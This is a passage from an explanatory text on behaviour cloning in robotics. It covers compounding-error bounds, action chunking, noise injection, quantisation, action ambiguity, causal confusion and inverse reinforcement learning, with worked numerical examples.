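So far, the example shows only that a policy with low training error *can* fail. As in Ross and Bagnell's example for discrete actions, a sensible learner would avoid the failing policy, here by choosing one with no slope. Simchowitz and colleagues address this weakness with a task in which every reasonable choice of slope risks failure.

The core of their proof is a pair of systems, which we can again picture as cars. Each has a sideways offset y and a heading v. Without any steering, the two cars move as follows (the numbers come from setting the construction's one free parameter to 1/4):

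| | Next offset | Next heading |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting car | 1.25y + 0.375v | −0.375y + 0.5v |
| Swinging car | −0.9375y + 0.375v | 0.5v |

Both cars are open-loop stable. The drifting car's offset would grow by 25 per cent a step on its own, but it also turns the heading the other way, which then pulls the car back. The swinging car crosses to the other side at every step, ending a little closer to the centre each time.

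Each car has its own expert, and both experts keep the offset y at zero. When y is 0, both steer by −0.375v to cancel the effect of the heading, so the recordings from the two cars are identical. The experts would steer differently only if y were not zero, which never happens near the centre.

If the learner copies the steering it has seen, it cancels the heading's effect and so also removes the force that was pulling the drifting car back. If a is the learner's response to an offset, each step now multiplies the offset by 1.25 + a in the drifting car and by a − 0.9375 in the swinging car. The drifting car is stable only if a is below −0.25, and the swinging car only if a is above −0.0625, so no value stabilises both. The best compromise is a ≈ −0.156, which makes an offset grow by about 9 per cent a step in either car, or by a factor of 88 over 50 steps. Not steering at all would be safe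 in both cars, but it contradicts the recordings wherever v is not zero.

The proof also needs a way for the learner to end up off centre, so half of the drives start in a separate region, where the right action follows a curved function that the learner has to estimate from n demonstrations. The expert's action there puts the car exactly at the centre in one step, while the learner's action leaves it off centre by the learner's estimation error, and this offset then grows.

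The theorem needs three restrictions on the learned policy. It must be smooth, so that near the centre its response to an offset is a fixed number like a. It must be Markovian, with no memory and no clock. And if it is random, the random part must have the same distribution in every state, as when a policy adds a bell curve of fixed width to its chosen angle. Simchowitz and colleagues call such policies simple. Write ε_n for the training error that is achievable with n demonstrations, summed over the episode. They prove that for every algorithm that returns simple policies, there is a task on which

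$$\text{shortfall}\;\ge\; c\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where L bounds the policy's slope, M bounds how fast the slope changes, and c doesn't depend on H or n. The system is open-loop stable, and closed-loop stable under its expert. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and an ordinary simple policy achieves the small training error. The failure isn't a freak event either, as a second theorem shows that losses of this size occur with a probability that stays above a fixed constant.

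With a base of 1.05, exponential growth is mild over short episodes. The H² bound for discrete actions is H times the training error of a whole episode, and 1.05^H overtakes H only at about 93 steps. But 1.05^H doubles roughly every 14 steps. If ε_n falls as 1/n, which is one of the cases the theorem covers, keeping the error the same over 14 more steps requires twice as many demonstrations, and over 142 more steps about a thousand times as many.

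The theorem restricts the policy but not the training method, so it bears directly on the choice between learning from actions and learning from trajectories. It applies to cloning, to methods that infer a reward without running the learner, and even to methods given the true reward. If an objective uses only the recordings and returns a simple policy, scoring whole trajectories does no better than scoring single actions. However, this is a worst case constructed for the proof, in which the recorded offset near the centre is always exactly zero, and that is rare in real recordings.

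### Policies that escape the bound

Each of the three restrictions is necessary for this proof. Suppose a toy system's next state is either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, the learner doesn't know which, and a small error has left the system at x = 0.01. A smooth, deterministic policy responds with roughly u = kx, but no single k stops the error from growing in both cases. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that avoid this problem.

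A policy with a clock can use u = −1.5x on odd steps and u = 1.5x on even steps. One of these cancels the state and the other triples it, so the state reaches at most 0.03 before it drops to zero. A policy with memory can do even better by working out the multiplier from the current and previous states. This works even if the 1.5 is also unknown.

The policy can use randomness instead of the clock. At each step it chooses u = 1.5x or u = −1.5x with equal probability, so the size of its random push depends on the state. One choice sends the state to zero, where it stays, and the other triples its distance from zero. After ten steps only one run in 1,024 is still away from zero, but that run is 590 units away, so the average distance has grown from 0.01 to 0.58. If a step can lose at most one point of reward, though, the average loss at the tenth step is below 0.001.

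The last way to avoid exponential error growth is to use a policy that is deterministic but not smooth. It divides the distances from zero into bands, each reaching nine times as far as the one inside it, and alternates between the two responses from band to band. If the response in one band is wrong, the state soon moves out into the next band, where the response is right, so the state never grows by more than a factor of nine.

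These policies are illustrations that work on the particular tasks in the proof but aren't guaranteed to work on others. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for smooth policies whose randomness may depend on the state. Under a measure that gives extra weight to rare large losses, the error still grows exponentially at first, then levels off. With more data, that level shrinks more slowly than the training error does.

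None of these ways to avoid exponential error growth works in general if the system is stable under the expert's control but unstable without it, like a bicycle. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order min(2^H ε_n, 1) for every algorithm that learns from the expert's recordings, including those whose policies have memory, randomness and jumps. A training error of one in a million can then reduce the reward by a constant amount after about 20 steps. The proof needs many state dimensions, at least 43 for an episode of 100 steps, because with only a few, a policy can try out the possible responses.

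They also simulated the open-loop stable construction, with a four-dimensional state, 8,192 demonstrations and drives of up to 32 steps. They measured the largest offset in the direction where the expert's offset is always zero. For a plain network trained with squared loss, this offset rose during training even as the loss on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies, which sample an action by gradually turning random noise into one, did better. They did better still when they carried out four or eight predicted actions before observing the state again. Zero control and purely random control had larger errors at the start but ended with smaller ones than every learned policy.

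The simulation counted offsets in only one direction, so the last result doesn't show how well a policy that does nothing copies the expert in other respects. It does confirm that the learned feedback causes the damage, since the system recovers by itself without any feedback.

### Recordings that include small mistakes

Another way to avoid exponential error growth is to change the data. Suppose that on the trough-shaped road the expert never steers, and gusts spread the recorded positions evenly between −1 and 1. This spread raises the average training error of the bad policy, u = 0.2x + 0.01, from 0.01 to about 0.1, so cloning is less likely to choose it.

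Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the recorded states at each step after the first have a smooth, spread-out probability density, and that the system is closed-loop stable under the expert, though it need not be open-loop stable. Plain cloning with a smooth policy then has a shortfall that grows only in proportion to H times the training error, plus a term for the edges of the distribution. The density condition is hard to meet because a good expert removes the variation that the theorem requires, a problem Pomerleau also had with careful drivers.

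One remedy is to disturb the expert on purpose. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse one way to do this in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In half of the demonstrations, the expert drives normally. In the other half, the equipment adds a small random push of size up to σ to each action before carrying it out, but records the action the expert intended. The cloned policy is then trained on all the demonstrations. On the trough-shaped road, pushes of up to 0.1 would give the recorded positions a standard deviation of about 0.13, enough for the wrong slope to show up in the training error.

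They measure error by the squared distance between the learner's trajectory and the expert's, summed over the episode. If the expert makes the system closed-loop stable, and the expert, the learned policy and the system are all smooth, this error is at most of order H/σ² times the squared training error. The noise level σ can be as large as the smoothness allows, so it needn't shrink with the training error. The bound has no exponential term, even for systems that are unstable without the expert. The 2^H bound doesn't apply here because it assumes that the recordings contain only the expert's undisturbed driving.

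Recording the disturbed action would put noise into the labels. Using only disturbed drives would make the recordings drift away from the expert's normal path, because the effects of left and right pushes don't cancel when the response is curved. Zhang and colleagues construct two experts that a learner could distinguish perfectly from a single normal drive. If the learner sees only disturbed drives and the action has many dimensions, an error of order σ⁴ remains even after a large number of demonstrations.

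The noise doesn't need to be aimed in any particular direction, because it affects the state only through the actions, just as a learner's mistakes do. It therefore spreads the recordings most in the directions in which mistakes would grow fastest. This gives much of the benefit of DAgger without running the learner or asking the expert for more labels. However, someone has to demonstrate the task while the equipment jolts the controls, which Zhang and colleagues concede may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

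### Carrying out several actions before looking again

If feedback from an imperfect policy makes errors grow, less frequent feedback might be safer. An *action chunk* is a group of future actions that the policy predicts together from one observation, and the *execution length* is the number of those actions it executes before the next observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for open-loop stable systems with a long enough execution length, the squared trajectory error is at most a constant times the squared training error, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.

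Their proof treats a chunk as if the learner had computed it by running its policy on an imagined version of the system. The imagined version can be quite wrong, but the policy must be closed-loop stable on it. Take the bad policy again, u = 0.2x + 0.01, and suppose the learner's imagined road is x' = 0.5x + u. On this road the policy looks fine, since the position shrinks by 30 per cent a step, apart from the small constant push. On the real road, leaving out that constant push, a chunk of k actions multiplies the starting offset by

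$$2\times 0.9^{k}-0.7^{k}.$$

For k = 1 this is 1.1, the same growth as before. It is still 1.01 for k = 5, but falls to 0.95 for k = 6 and 0.67 for k = 10. With the constant push, the car is 0.26 units from the centre after 50 steps when using chunks of ten, compared with 11.6 when using single actions. The errors on the expert's recordings rise slightly, to at most 0.017.

While a chunk of actions runs, the system's stable dynamics shrink the error, and the policy cannot react to the error in a way that makes it worse. The chunk length needed to guarantee that errors stay controlled grows only logarithmically with the stability constants and the policy's slope. Predicting ten actions but carrying out only the first does not provide this guarantee, because the policy still reacts at every step.

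The theorem assumes that the learned policy is stable on its imagined system, which ordinary behavior cloning does not enforce. The theorem also depends on open-loop stability. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking badly hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not open-loop stable.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, drop the requirement that the system corrects itself. They assume only that neither the dynamics nor the policies magnify differences. If two copies of the system differ by e in state and by d in action, their next states differ by at most e + d, and a policy's actions in two states differ by no more than the states do.

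Suppose the learner's state is off by e. If the learner chooses a new action at every step, its next action can be off by another e, plus its training error ε. The next state can then be off by 2e, and after H steps the error can reach the order of 2^H ε. If the learner instead commits to a chunk of k actions, all k depend on the state at the start of the chunk, so each adds at most e. After k steps the error is at most (k + 1)e instead of 2^k e. Over the H/k chunks in an episode, the growth factor is (k + 1)^(H/k).

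| Actions per chunk (k) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor for H = 20 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 | 1,296 | 121 | 21 |

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same upper bound for a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on the observation from k steps ago. The calculation is the same because errors over the next k steps depend on states the learner has already visited, where errors had less time to accumulate. A delayed policy makes as many decisions per episode as an ordinary one, so the improved bound can't come from making fewer decisions, which is a common explanation for why chunks work.

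All of this assumes that the policy predicts the whole chunk, or the delayed action, with the same small error ε. An action ten steps ahead is often harder to predict, especially if something unexpected can happen in between. For H = 20 and k = 10, the chunk's error could be over 8,000 times as large before its bound became worse than the single-step bound. For a fixed k, though, the factor still grows exponentially with H, reaching about 7 × 10²⁰ for k = 10 and H = 200. The growth becomes polynomial only if chunks get longer in proportion to the episode.

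The lower bound of 2^H also calls for caution, because Lazzati and colleagues show only that a policy with small training error can lose this much on some task. They don't show that a good algorithm would return such a policy. The result of Simchowitz and colleagues is stronger here because it covers every algorithm that returns simple policies.

### Controllers that keep the robot steady

Engineers often build open-loop stability into robots. In many robot arms, the learned policy outputs a target position instead of raw motor forces, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and corrects disturbances on the way. Zhang and colleagues point out that the arm and controller together behave like an open-loop stable system whose actions are target positions.

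Adam Block and colleagues had used this idea in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023). In their method, low-level controllers stabilise the robot around the demonstrated paths, while a generative model, such as a diffusion policy, imitates the expert's higher-level choices. They also smooth the policy with random noise, so that nearby states lead to overlapping distributions of actions. This gives cloning a guarantee without further labels from the expert, but the method requires the stabilising controllers, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe it as complex.

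Position control greatly changes how fast errors grow. In the extreme case, the arm reaches its target within one step, so the next state is simply the action. The new state is then off by the old error plus ε, so the error grows linearly, to about tε after t steps. The total over an episode is of order H²ε, as for discrete actions. With chunks or delays of k steps, the learner adds a new ε only once every k steps, so the total falls to about H²ε/k. Lazzati and colleagues give both rates in a footnote, and these may be more relevant to robots of this kind than the exponential theorems.

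### Rounding actions into bins

Some robot policies use the same architecture as language models and so need a finite list of possible actions. Their designers round each continuous action to a representative value, a step called *quantisation*. For example, splitting a 60-degree steering range into 100 equal bins gives a rounding error of at most 0.3 degrees. Rounding makes exact matches and guarantees based on log loss possible again. But the policy now carries out the rounded action, and the rounding error can compound like any other error.

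Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, give conditions under which it doesn't compound exponentially. Write ε_q for the rounding error, with |Π| and n as before. For an expert whose actions vary at random, the shortfall is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}+H^2\varepsilon_q ,$$

provided that the system is open-loop stable around the expert's trajectories and every candidate policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense. Two nearby states must lead to the same action except with a small probability, which shrinks in proportion to the distance between the states. When a learner has drifted slightly, it then usually does exactly what it would have done on the expert's path. With H = 100, and leaving constants out, ε_q has to be below 0.0001 for the rounding term to stay under one point of reward.

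A deterministic expert can't meet this condition unless its action never changes, since a slightly different state gives a slightly different angle. Cao and Xie therefore use a relaxed version that ignores differences of a few bin widths. Equal bins satisfy it when the expert is smooth, because rounding to them never moves an action far. A learned codebook, whose representative actions are fitted to the data, may not satisfy it. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert in which a learned codebook has a tiny average rounding error on the recordings, yet the rounded policy loses a constant amount of reward per step, even with unlimited data.

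Their analysis also covers policies without rounding, where it seems to conflict with the exponential theorem. Cao and Xie prove that if the system is open-loop stable in the same sense, a learner with the probabilistic smoothness property has a shortfall of at most order H times its total training error. A policy that adds bell-curve noise of fixed width σ to its angle has this property, but it is also a simple policy, for which errors can grow exponentially. Both results can hold because the bound never becomes small for such a policy when the expert is deterministic. The bound hides a factor that grows like 1/σ, because neighbouring bell curves overlap less as they narrow, and the noise itself adds training error of order σ.

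More data can't remove the effect of rounding. Cao and Xie prove that even in a stable system, a loss of order Hε_q is unavoidable in the worst case, on top of the loss from having finitely many demonstrations. To get from H²ε_q down to this level, they propose learning a model of the system as well as a policy. The learner runs its policy on the model from the real initial state, then carries out the resulting actions without looking at the real state again, in effect treating the whole episode as a single chunk. This method doesn't require a smooth policy, but the model must stay accurate for all H steps, and Cao and Xie suggest using it over shorter stretches.

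## When one situation has several recorded actions

Action ambiguity, unlike compounding error, can spoil a policy even on the expert's own states. Sometimes several actions are equally good, and sometimes the expert remembers something that the policy can't observe. A related problem arises when the recorded actions are perfectly consistent but fit more than one account of what the expert was reacting to. These problems need different remedies, and the natural remedy for a missing memory can cause the confusion about what the expert was reacting to. (Recordings also leave the expert's reward ambiguous, which matters for methods that infer one.)

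### Averaging left and right

Write −1 for steering left around the obstacle, +1 for steering right and 0 for driving straight on. If half of the recorded drives go each way, a policy that outputs the single value u has an average squared loss of

$$\tfrac12(u+1)^2+\tfrac12(u-1)^2=u^2+1 .$$

The loss is smallest at u = 0, where it is 1. Steering left or right, as every driver did, gives a loss of 2. So crashing minimizes the training objective, and more data only makes the policy more likely to learn to crash. If 70 per cent of the drivers go right, the best output is 0.4, which is still an action no driver took.

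Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, call a state multimodal if the expert's actions there fall into two or more sets with a gap between them. The average of such actions usually lies in none of the sets. Their standard example is a robot arm that can reach the same point with its joints in two quite different positions. Averaging the joint angles can give a position that doesn't reach the point. Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulate by Seeing*, tested the obstacle problem on a real robot. They used 100 demonstrations, half going left around the obstacle and half going right, and squared-loss cloning failed in all 20 trials.

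A policy that can represent both peaks avoids the average. If it gives separate probabilities to left, straight and right, its log loss is lowest when they are one half, zero and one half. Log loss alone isn't enough, because a single bell curve with an adjustable width would fit these recordings with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its most likely action would still be to drive into the obstacle. The policy also has to carry out one sampled action, since averaging many samples from a two-peaked policy gives 0 again.

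The averaging argument assumes that the policy can't tell left-going drives from right-going ones, which stops being true once the state reflects the driver's choice. Suppose that at some distance from the obstacle, the cars going right are spread around a point 0.2 metres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the cars going left mirror them. Counting right as 1 and left as −1, Bayes' rule gives an average recorded action of tanh(5x) at x metres right of centre. This is 0 in the exact centre, 0.46 at 10 centimetres and 0.96 at 40 centimetres. A squared-loss policy that is 10 centimetres right of centre steers right almost half as hard as the drivers did, which takes it to positions where a larger share of the recorded drives go right. The car hits the obstacle only if it stays close to the centre until it is too late to turn.

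Even a two-peaked policy can keep switching sides, as in the earlier two-step example, until the observation shows which side it has chosen. How many such states real tasks contain has to be measured, and Datres and colleagues found few in standard simulated benchmarks.

### An expert who counts to five

Ambiguity can also arise when the expert is always sure which action to take. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call an expert *Markovian* if the action depends only on the current observation, and *non-Markovian* if it also depends on earlier observations or on a hidden state such as a plan or a count. They argue that human demonstrators are inevitably non-Markovian.

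Lazzati and colleagues give an example from Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. In one task, a person steers a robot arm down to a drawer handle, pauses for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulls. The scene hardly changes during the pause. On a held-out demonstration, a policy that saw only the current observation predicted the person's actions about as well as a delayed policy did, except during the pause, around step 80, when its error was much higher.

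Suppose the expert always waits exactly five steps and then pulls. Each recording then contains six decisions in what looks like the same state, five to wait and one to pull. A memoryless policy trained with log loss learns to wait with probability 5/6, and the chance that it waits exactly five steps is

$$\left(\tfrac56\right)^5\times\tfrac16\approx 0.067 .$$

When the policy samples its actions, it pulls immediately in 17 per cent of episodes and waits ten steps or longer in 16 per cent. If it always takes the likelier action instead, it waits forever. A policy trained with squared loss, where 0 means waiting and 1 means pulling at full speed, outputs 1/6 and moves slowly away from the handle before the grip has closed.

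If a memoryless policy without a clock waits with probability p at each step, it waits exactly five steps with probability p⁵(1 − p). This is largest at p = 5/6, so no other such policy reproduces the pause better. Maximising the likelihood of whole trajectories therefore leads to the same policy, since none of the available policies track how many steps have passed.

Giving the policy a short memory helps only slightly. A policy that sees the last two frames can recognise the first step of the pause, because the arm was still moving in the frame before. The other five decisions look the same to it, and in four of them the recorded action is to wait. The chance of waiting exactly five steps becomes (4/5)⁴ × 1/5, or 8.2 per cent. The policy needs six frames to get the pause right every time.

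Lazzati and colleagues also have broader evidence that people don't act on the current observation alone. Across Libero-90, their networks predicted the person's action best from the observation ten steps earlier. If the action depended only on the current observation, an older one couldn't contain more information about it. But this comparison uses the error of trained networks, which also depends on what is easy to learn from limited demonstrations, so it suggests that people use earlier observations but doesn't prove it.

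### What a memoryless policy can still match

A policy that waits for the right length of time in only 7 per cent of episodes may still lose no reward. Lazzati and colleagues point out that if the environment is fully observed and Markovian, a memoryless policy that knows the current step number can reproduce a non-Markovian expert's distribution of states. The same argument covers actions.

Write d_h(s, a) for the probability that the expert is in state s and takes action a at step h, and d_h(s) for the probability of being in state s at that step. Let the learner choose actions in the same proportions as the expert did in that state at that step:

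$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{d_h(s,a)}{d_h(s)} .$$

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, log-loss cloning finds this policy if the step number is part of its input. Both start from the same distribution of states. If their state distributions agree at step h, then so do their distributions of state-action pairs, by the choice of π_h. The probability of each state s′ at the next step is

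$$d_{h+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a} d_h(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

and everything on the right is the same for both, so they agree at step h + 1 too, and so on to the end of the episode. The expert's memory doesn't matter, because the environment responds only to the current state and action.

The learner therefore has the same *occupancy* as the expert, meaning that it visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does. If the reward at each step depends only on the state and action, the learner's total reward is the same as the expert's on average. Similarly, if the expert never enters a crashed state, the learner never does either.

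The trajectories can still differ. For example, an expert might tap a table twice with the same hand, choosing the hand at random in each demonstration. If the state doesn't record the taps, the memoryless learner picks a hand at random for each tap, so half of its trajectories use both hands, which the expert's never do. Both average 1 point if each left tap earns a point, but if the point is for using the same hand twice, the expert always gets it and the learner gets it half the time. However, this second reward can be written as a sum over steps only if the state records the first tap, and then the learner could see which hand was used and use it again.

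Matching the distribution of trajectories is sufficient for matching the reward, but not necessary. The bounds of Foster and colleagues, which use the Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions, can therefore be very pessimistic when a memoryless learner imitates an expert with memory. So can Ross and Bagnell's bound. At the drawer handle, the memoryless policy and the expert choose different actions in an average of 28 per cent of the six decisions. Averaged over a 100-step episode, this gives an ε of about 0.017 and an εH² of about 167, so the bound is vacuous even if the wrong pauses lose no reward.

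For robots, the weak point of the occupancy argument is its assumption that the policy sees the full state. If the pause gives the gripper five steps to close, a policy that can see how far the gripper has closed faces no ambiguity, because the state changes at every step. If nothing relevant changes during the pause, a pause of the wrong length only wastes or saves time. The wrong length does harm when the gripper is closing where the camera can't see it, because the policy that waits with probability 5/6 at each step then pulls too early in 60 per cent of episodes.

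The step number helps with this only if the arm reaches the handle at about the same step in every recording. A policy given the step number reproduces the pause exactly if the arrival time is always the same, but the number gives little information about how long the arm has been waiting if arrival times vary widely. Lazzati and colleagues note that most robot policies aren't given the step number. In the example, a policy without it still waits five steps on average. This is fine if the episode has no deadline, but the policy will sometimes miss a deadline that the expert always meets.

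### Causal confusion

Adding past observations to the policy's input can supply a missing memory, but it can also make the policy worse, because those observations contain traces of the expert's past actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts most of the recorded braking correctly, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to rely on seeing the pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

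In the recordings, the previous state and action influence both the light and the driver's next action, so the light is correlated with braking but doesn't cause it. The correlation is just as strong in held-out recordings, so ordinary validation doesn't reveal the mistake. The correlation no longer holds when the policy drives, because the policy's own actions determine whether the light is on. De Haan and colleagues call this failure *causal misidentification*, though it is now usually called causal confusion.

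They tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the input in five tasks. These were MountainCar (a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. For comparison, they trained networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but with random noise in place of the previous action or with the original game screen. All the policies reached a validation error near zero, but the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward or never reached it. In Pong, they had a lower validation loss than the policies that earned more reward.

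MountainCar shows why a learner might rely on the previous action when it is included as an input. The expert's action depends on two variables, which share 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with it. The previous action doesn't cause the expert's choice, but it shares 0.65 bits, more than the first of those variables.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce figures from Dequan Wang and others' study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which only one of two policies received the car's past positions.

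| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse by every measure. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the spreads are wide (5.72 around the 6.49 collisions, for example) and nobody showed which input the policy was misusing. However, the task was more realistic, and no one added a misleading symbol to it.

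### Policies that copy their last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that many reported cases of causal confusion share one source, the *copycat problem*. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 60 steps and then driving for 40. A policy that repeats the previous action gets 99 of the 100 steps right, but when it controls the car, it never leaves the light. The policy can usually infer the previous action from two consecutive camera frames, even if it doesn't receive that action directly.

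The whole-episode measure from the proofs for discrete actions makes this failure easier to understand. The copycat is wrong on 1 per cent of steps but in every recording that contains a green light. A learner that had to fit every recorded step perfectly would reject it after one such recording. Networks usually only have to reach a small average error, and ten such recordings contain 1,000 actions but only ten examples of driving off. The rare steps on which the expert changes action provide most of the information about why the expert acts, but they contribute very little to the average loss.

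Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot-control tasks. They hid the velocities, so that a single frame left out part of the state, and gave the policy two frames. To measure repetition, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with a prediction error about eight times smaller in Hopper and nearly 40 times smaller in Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah policies never started to move.

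They then trained policies to discard information about the previous action, except what it shares with the next action. An adversary network learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features and the correct next action, while the policy learns features that make this prediction difficult. The table gives the average reward per episode. Higher is better, including in Reacher, where the rewards are negative.

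| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, copying discouraged | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The second frame raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, though only slightly in Hopper, so the results don't support the stronger claim that history makes cloning worse. Copying seems to have cancelled part of the benefit. In Hopper, a simpler version of the method, with only the adversary, predicted the expert's actions with ten times the squared error of ordinary two-frame cloning but earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293), so training error was a very poor guide to execution error there. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement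 was not yet significant on tasks with camera images, which are closer to real driving.

Objectives that involve the learner's own rollouts have a natural advantage in dealing with causal confusion. A policy that brakes only when the light is on will produce rollouts in which it fails to brake for a pedestrian ahead, and GAIL's classifier can learn to detect them. On Hopper, De Haan and colleagues found no significant difference between GAIL's learning curves with and without the previous action in the input. They had no comparable evidence from other environments, since GAIL did no better than chance on the Atari games and they didn't run it on MountainCar. GAIL also needed about 1,500 episodes of practice. Their own method trains one network to act on any subset of the inputs, then tries out subsets in the environment and favours those that earn more reward. It needed only tens of episodes,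 but it requires either a total reward for each episode or an expert who answers queries.

*Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports the opposite result for GAIL, which failed along with every other baseline when a confounding input was present. The paper treats the problem as transfer to changed conditions, so GAIL's training rollouts may not have included the confounding input as it appeared in the test. If so, the two results are consistent, and rollouts protect a policy only against correlations that stop holding during training.

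### How ambiguity and drift feed each other

Drift can begin at an ambiguous state. In Lazzati and colleagues' drawer task, the memoryless policy left the demonstrator's path at the pause and then reached states that the recordings didn't cover. With the invented numbers above, the arm pulls away from the handle with a half-closed gripper in 60 per cent of episodes. No recording shows how to continue from there, so the error can compound.

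Drift can also lead a policy into ambiguous states. An expert who has chosen a side spends little time in the middle, but a learner with small steering errors may return there and face the choice again. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated kitchen, where the robot must complete several small tasks in any order. When the robot was close to two tasks, a policy with two frames of context sometimes switched from one to the other and completed neither. In one case, the robot approached a light switch, abruptly turned towards a stove knob and collided with the scene. On a furniture task, robots repeated the movements that line up a table leg and never inserted it, although each movement looked like a demonstrated one.

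Labels for the states that the learner reaches don't solve both problems, because they can't supply a memory that the policy lacks. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the furniture task with HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the expert takes over when the learner is failing. They started from 200 demonstrations by a scripted expert with hidden pauses and counts, then added 40 corrections in each of three rounds. The corrections reduced ordinary manipulation failures, such as missed insertions, but didn't eliminate the endless alignment or idling, because the expert giving them had the same hidden pauses and counts.

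DAgger was much more effective against copying. In Wen and colleagues' Walker2D task, 1,000 expert queries raised the reward from 592 to 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. The two frames contained most of the information the policy needed, and the new labels came from states where repeating the last action was wrong. In the furniture task, the missing information was more than two frames back, and Zeng and colleagues had more success when they lengthened the policy's context.

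## Objectives defined over whole trajectories

While a longer context changes only the policy's input, other methods change only the training objective, so that training also depends on the states the learner reaches. The oldest of these methods assume that the expert drives to achieve some goal, and try to infer that goal.

### Matching the expert's totals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximize it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A cloned policy copies the turns, so it has nothing to copy at an intersection the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might find that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and the robot can look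 for such roads anywhere.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's algorithm of 2004, called *apprenticeship learning*, starts from a list of *features*. These are numbers that describe each step, such as the car's speed and whether it is touching the obstacle. The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights w. Adding up each feature over an episode, and averaging over episodes, gives a policy's *feature expectations*, μ(π). The policy's average total reward is then w · μ(π), and its distance from the expert's is

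$$\left|w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)-w\cdot\mu(\pi)\right|\;\le\;\|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\| .$$

If w has length at most 1 and the learner's and expert's feature expectations are within ε of each other, their total rewards are also within ε. This holds for every such w, so nobody has to know which reward the expert had in mind. The bound has no factor of H because μ already sums over the whole episode, including later errors in the drive caused by an early mistake.

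The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for the reward those weights define, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is small.

Suppose the two features count passes on the left and on the right, and the expert passes on each side half of the time, so μ(π_E) = (0.5, 0.5). The first policy always goes left and has (1, 0). Weights of about (−0.71, 0.71) give the expert its largest margin over this policy, 0.71, and the best policy for those weights always goes right. No weights now give the expert a higher score than both policies, so the algorithm stops. Neither policy matches the expert on its own, but choosing between them by coin toss before each drive gives the expert's average of (0.5, 0.5). The coin toss also fixes the side for the whole drive,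 which a memoryless cloned policy can't do.

How well this works depends on the features. If the only feature is the car's sideways position at the obstacle, passing it on the left half the time and on the right half the time averages to zero, the same as driving into it. Ho and Ermon (2016) argue more generally in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that, unless some combination of the features explains the expert's behaviour well, a policy can do as well as the expert on all of them without behaving like the expert. The algorithm also needs more than recordings, because each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem and running or simulating the resulting policy to find its feature expectations.

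### Many rewards for one behaviour

The inferred weights may differ from the expert's. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it fits any expert. Gammelli and colleagues call this problem *reward ambiguity*. It does little harm to plain imitation, because the guarantee above holds for all weights. It matters more when someone wants to reuse the reward in another city or on a robot with a different body, which is one of the main reasons to infer a reward. Two rewards that agree on the recorded drives can differ in the new setting.

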